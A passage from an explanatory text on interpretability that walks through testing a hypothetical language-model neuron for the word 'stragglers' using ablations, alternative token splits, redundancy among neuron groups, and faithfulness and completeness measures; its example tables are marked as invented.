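One can use the same design for a neuron by changing its activation at "st", keeping "rag" in the text, and measuring whether "glers" becomes more or less likely. A neuron in the last layer must have an effect of exactly zero, because no later position receives its output. For an earlier neuron, an effect would be evidence that it carries information about more than the next piece. After "st" and "rag", the model may give "glers" a probability near 1 anyway, so a context in which "straggly" is also possible would make a better test.

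### Four tests on one neuron

Suppose the "strag" neuron is in layer 12 of a 32-layer model. Its average activation is 2.9, and each unit of activation adds 0.8 to the logit of "glers". The neuron therefore adds 2.3 to that logit on average, which multiplies the odds of "glers" by about 10. The results below are all invented.

| Text | Position | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| st + rag + glers | rag | 2.9 |
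| st + rag + gly | rag | 2.8 |
| smug + glers | smug | 0.0 |
| jug + glers | jug | 0.1 |
| str + agg + lers | highest at any piece | 0.1 |
| st + rag + glers | glers | 0.1 |

The first test uses other words with the same next piece. The neuron does not fire before the "glers" of "smugglers" and "jugglers", so it is not a general neuron for predicting "glers". The opposite test uses a word that starts with the same pieces but ends differently. At "rag", the model has received the same two pieces of "stragglers" and "straggly", and only the context distinguishes them. The neuron fires almost equally in both cases, so it responds to the fragment regardless of which ending the context implies.

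Real neurons can be more selective than this. Shilov and colleagues describe a group of six neurons that promotes "each" only when "each other" is coming.

The second test splits the same word differently, which researchers can do by giving the model the tokens directly. A neuron that represents the word should respond to it in any split that the model can put back together. This neuron does not respond to str|agg|lers. Before drawing a conclusion, researchers have to check that the model can still recognize the word in the new split, for example by asking it what the word means. If it can't answer, the neuron's lack of response doesn't show which kind of neuron it is. Canonicity, the comparison with the word's single-token form, can't be used for this check because "stragglers" has no such form.

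In the third test, the neuron does not fire at "glers", the token that completes the word. This counts against the idea that the neuron represents the word but does not rule it out, because later tokens can attend to "rag" and read what the neuron wrote there.

The fourth test is to switch the neuron off and measure both the next token after "st" and "rag" and the answer to a later question, such as "The report mentions stragglers. Are they ahead of the group or behind it?" The rest of the text must not give the answer away. The whole word must already be in the prompt, because if the model had to write it, switching off the neuron might make it write a different word, and the question would then be about that word.

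| Switched off | Probability of "glers" | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 90% | 184 |
| the "strag" neuron | 47% | 182 |
| a random neuron in the same layer | 90% | 184 |

With 200 questions, a difference of two answers could easily be due to chance. The neuron matters for spelling the word, but there is no sign that it matters for understanding the word. When the model is very confident, the same change in the logit barely changes the probability, so comparing logits is safer.

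Other patterns would support other verdicts:

| Results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| fires before "glers" in unrelated words too; "glers" becomes less likely; answers stay the same | predicts a piece, whatever the word |
| fires on "st, rag" whatever follows and on no other split; "glers" becomes less likely; answers stay the same | detects a fragment and predicts how it continues |
| fires for the word in several splits; "glers" is unaffected; answers get worse | helps represent the word |
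| fires for the word in several splits; "glers" becomes less likely; answers get worse | helps represent the word and predicts its next piece |
| nothing changes when it is off | no verdict yet |

The invented neuron fits the second row. For the third and fourth rows, turning off the neuron must make the answers worse than turning off random neurons of similar activity does. A neuron that also fires on "laggards" may represent the meaning rather than this particular word. The best evidence would come from adding the neuron's activation as well as removing it. If researchers added it while the model read a text about "leaders" and the model then answered "behind", that would show that the neuron can carry the meaning by itself.

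### What redundancy can hide

The two missing answers in the fourth test might also mean that other neurons took over. Shilov and colleagues tested this in the group of six neurons that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off all other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except a few that are active on most prompts, and then tried all 64 combinations of the six. They used KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the model's prediction moved from the original.

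| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| only the strongest | 0.68 |
| all but the strongest | between 0.06 and 0.07 |
| all but the strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| none | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron could do most of the group's work alone, yet removing it from the full group changed almost nothing. Testing only that removal would have made the neuron seem irrelevant. Not every group is this redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

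The same could be true of the "strag" neuron. Suppose that four other neurons also supply information about what "stragglers" means:

| Switched off | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| nothing | 92% |
| the "strag" neuron | 91% |
| the other four | 79% |
| all five | 62% |
| five random neurons | 91% |

The neuron makes a difference of one point with the other four in place and 17 points without them. The verdict would then change to the one in the fourth row of the earlier table, at least for the usual split of the word, and the representation would belong to the group.

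Arora and colleagues use two measures for such groups. Let the score be the share of correct answers, and suppose it falls to 50 percent, the level of guessing, when every MLP neuron is fixed at its average. If the five neurons alone bring it back to 86 percent, then

faithfulness = (86 − 50) / (92 − 50) ≈ 0.86

completeness = (62 − 50) / (92 − 50) ≈ 0.29

The second line uses the score with the five neurons off and all others on. A perfect group would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. These five neurons are nearly enough for the task, but the completeness of 0.29 shows that other neurons carry some of the same information.

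Whole mechanisms can also do the same job. In the experiments on induction heads, the model could still copy ordinary English words after losing either the concept heads or the token heads, because either type can do it. If Feucht and colleagues had tested only this, neither type would have seemed to matter. They could separate the two only because they also tested nonsense, which has no meaning to copy, and translation, where there are no tokens to copy. A question about "stragglers" should likewise be one that the model cannot answer from the spelling alone.

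Finding the right group is often the hardest part. Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of up to 128 neurons and could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. In both their search and their tests, they measured only effects on the next token, so they would miss neurons that matter for a later question. Arora and colleagues' method can start from any difference between two logits and treats a neuron at each position separately. One could therefore start from the difference between the logits for "behind" and "ahead" in the answer and trace it back to the neurons at "st", "rag" and "glers".
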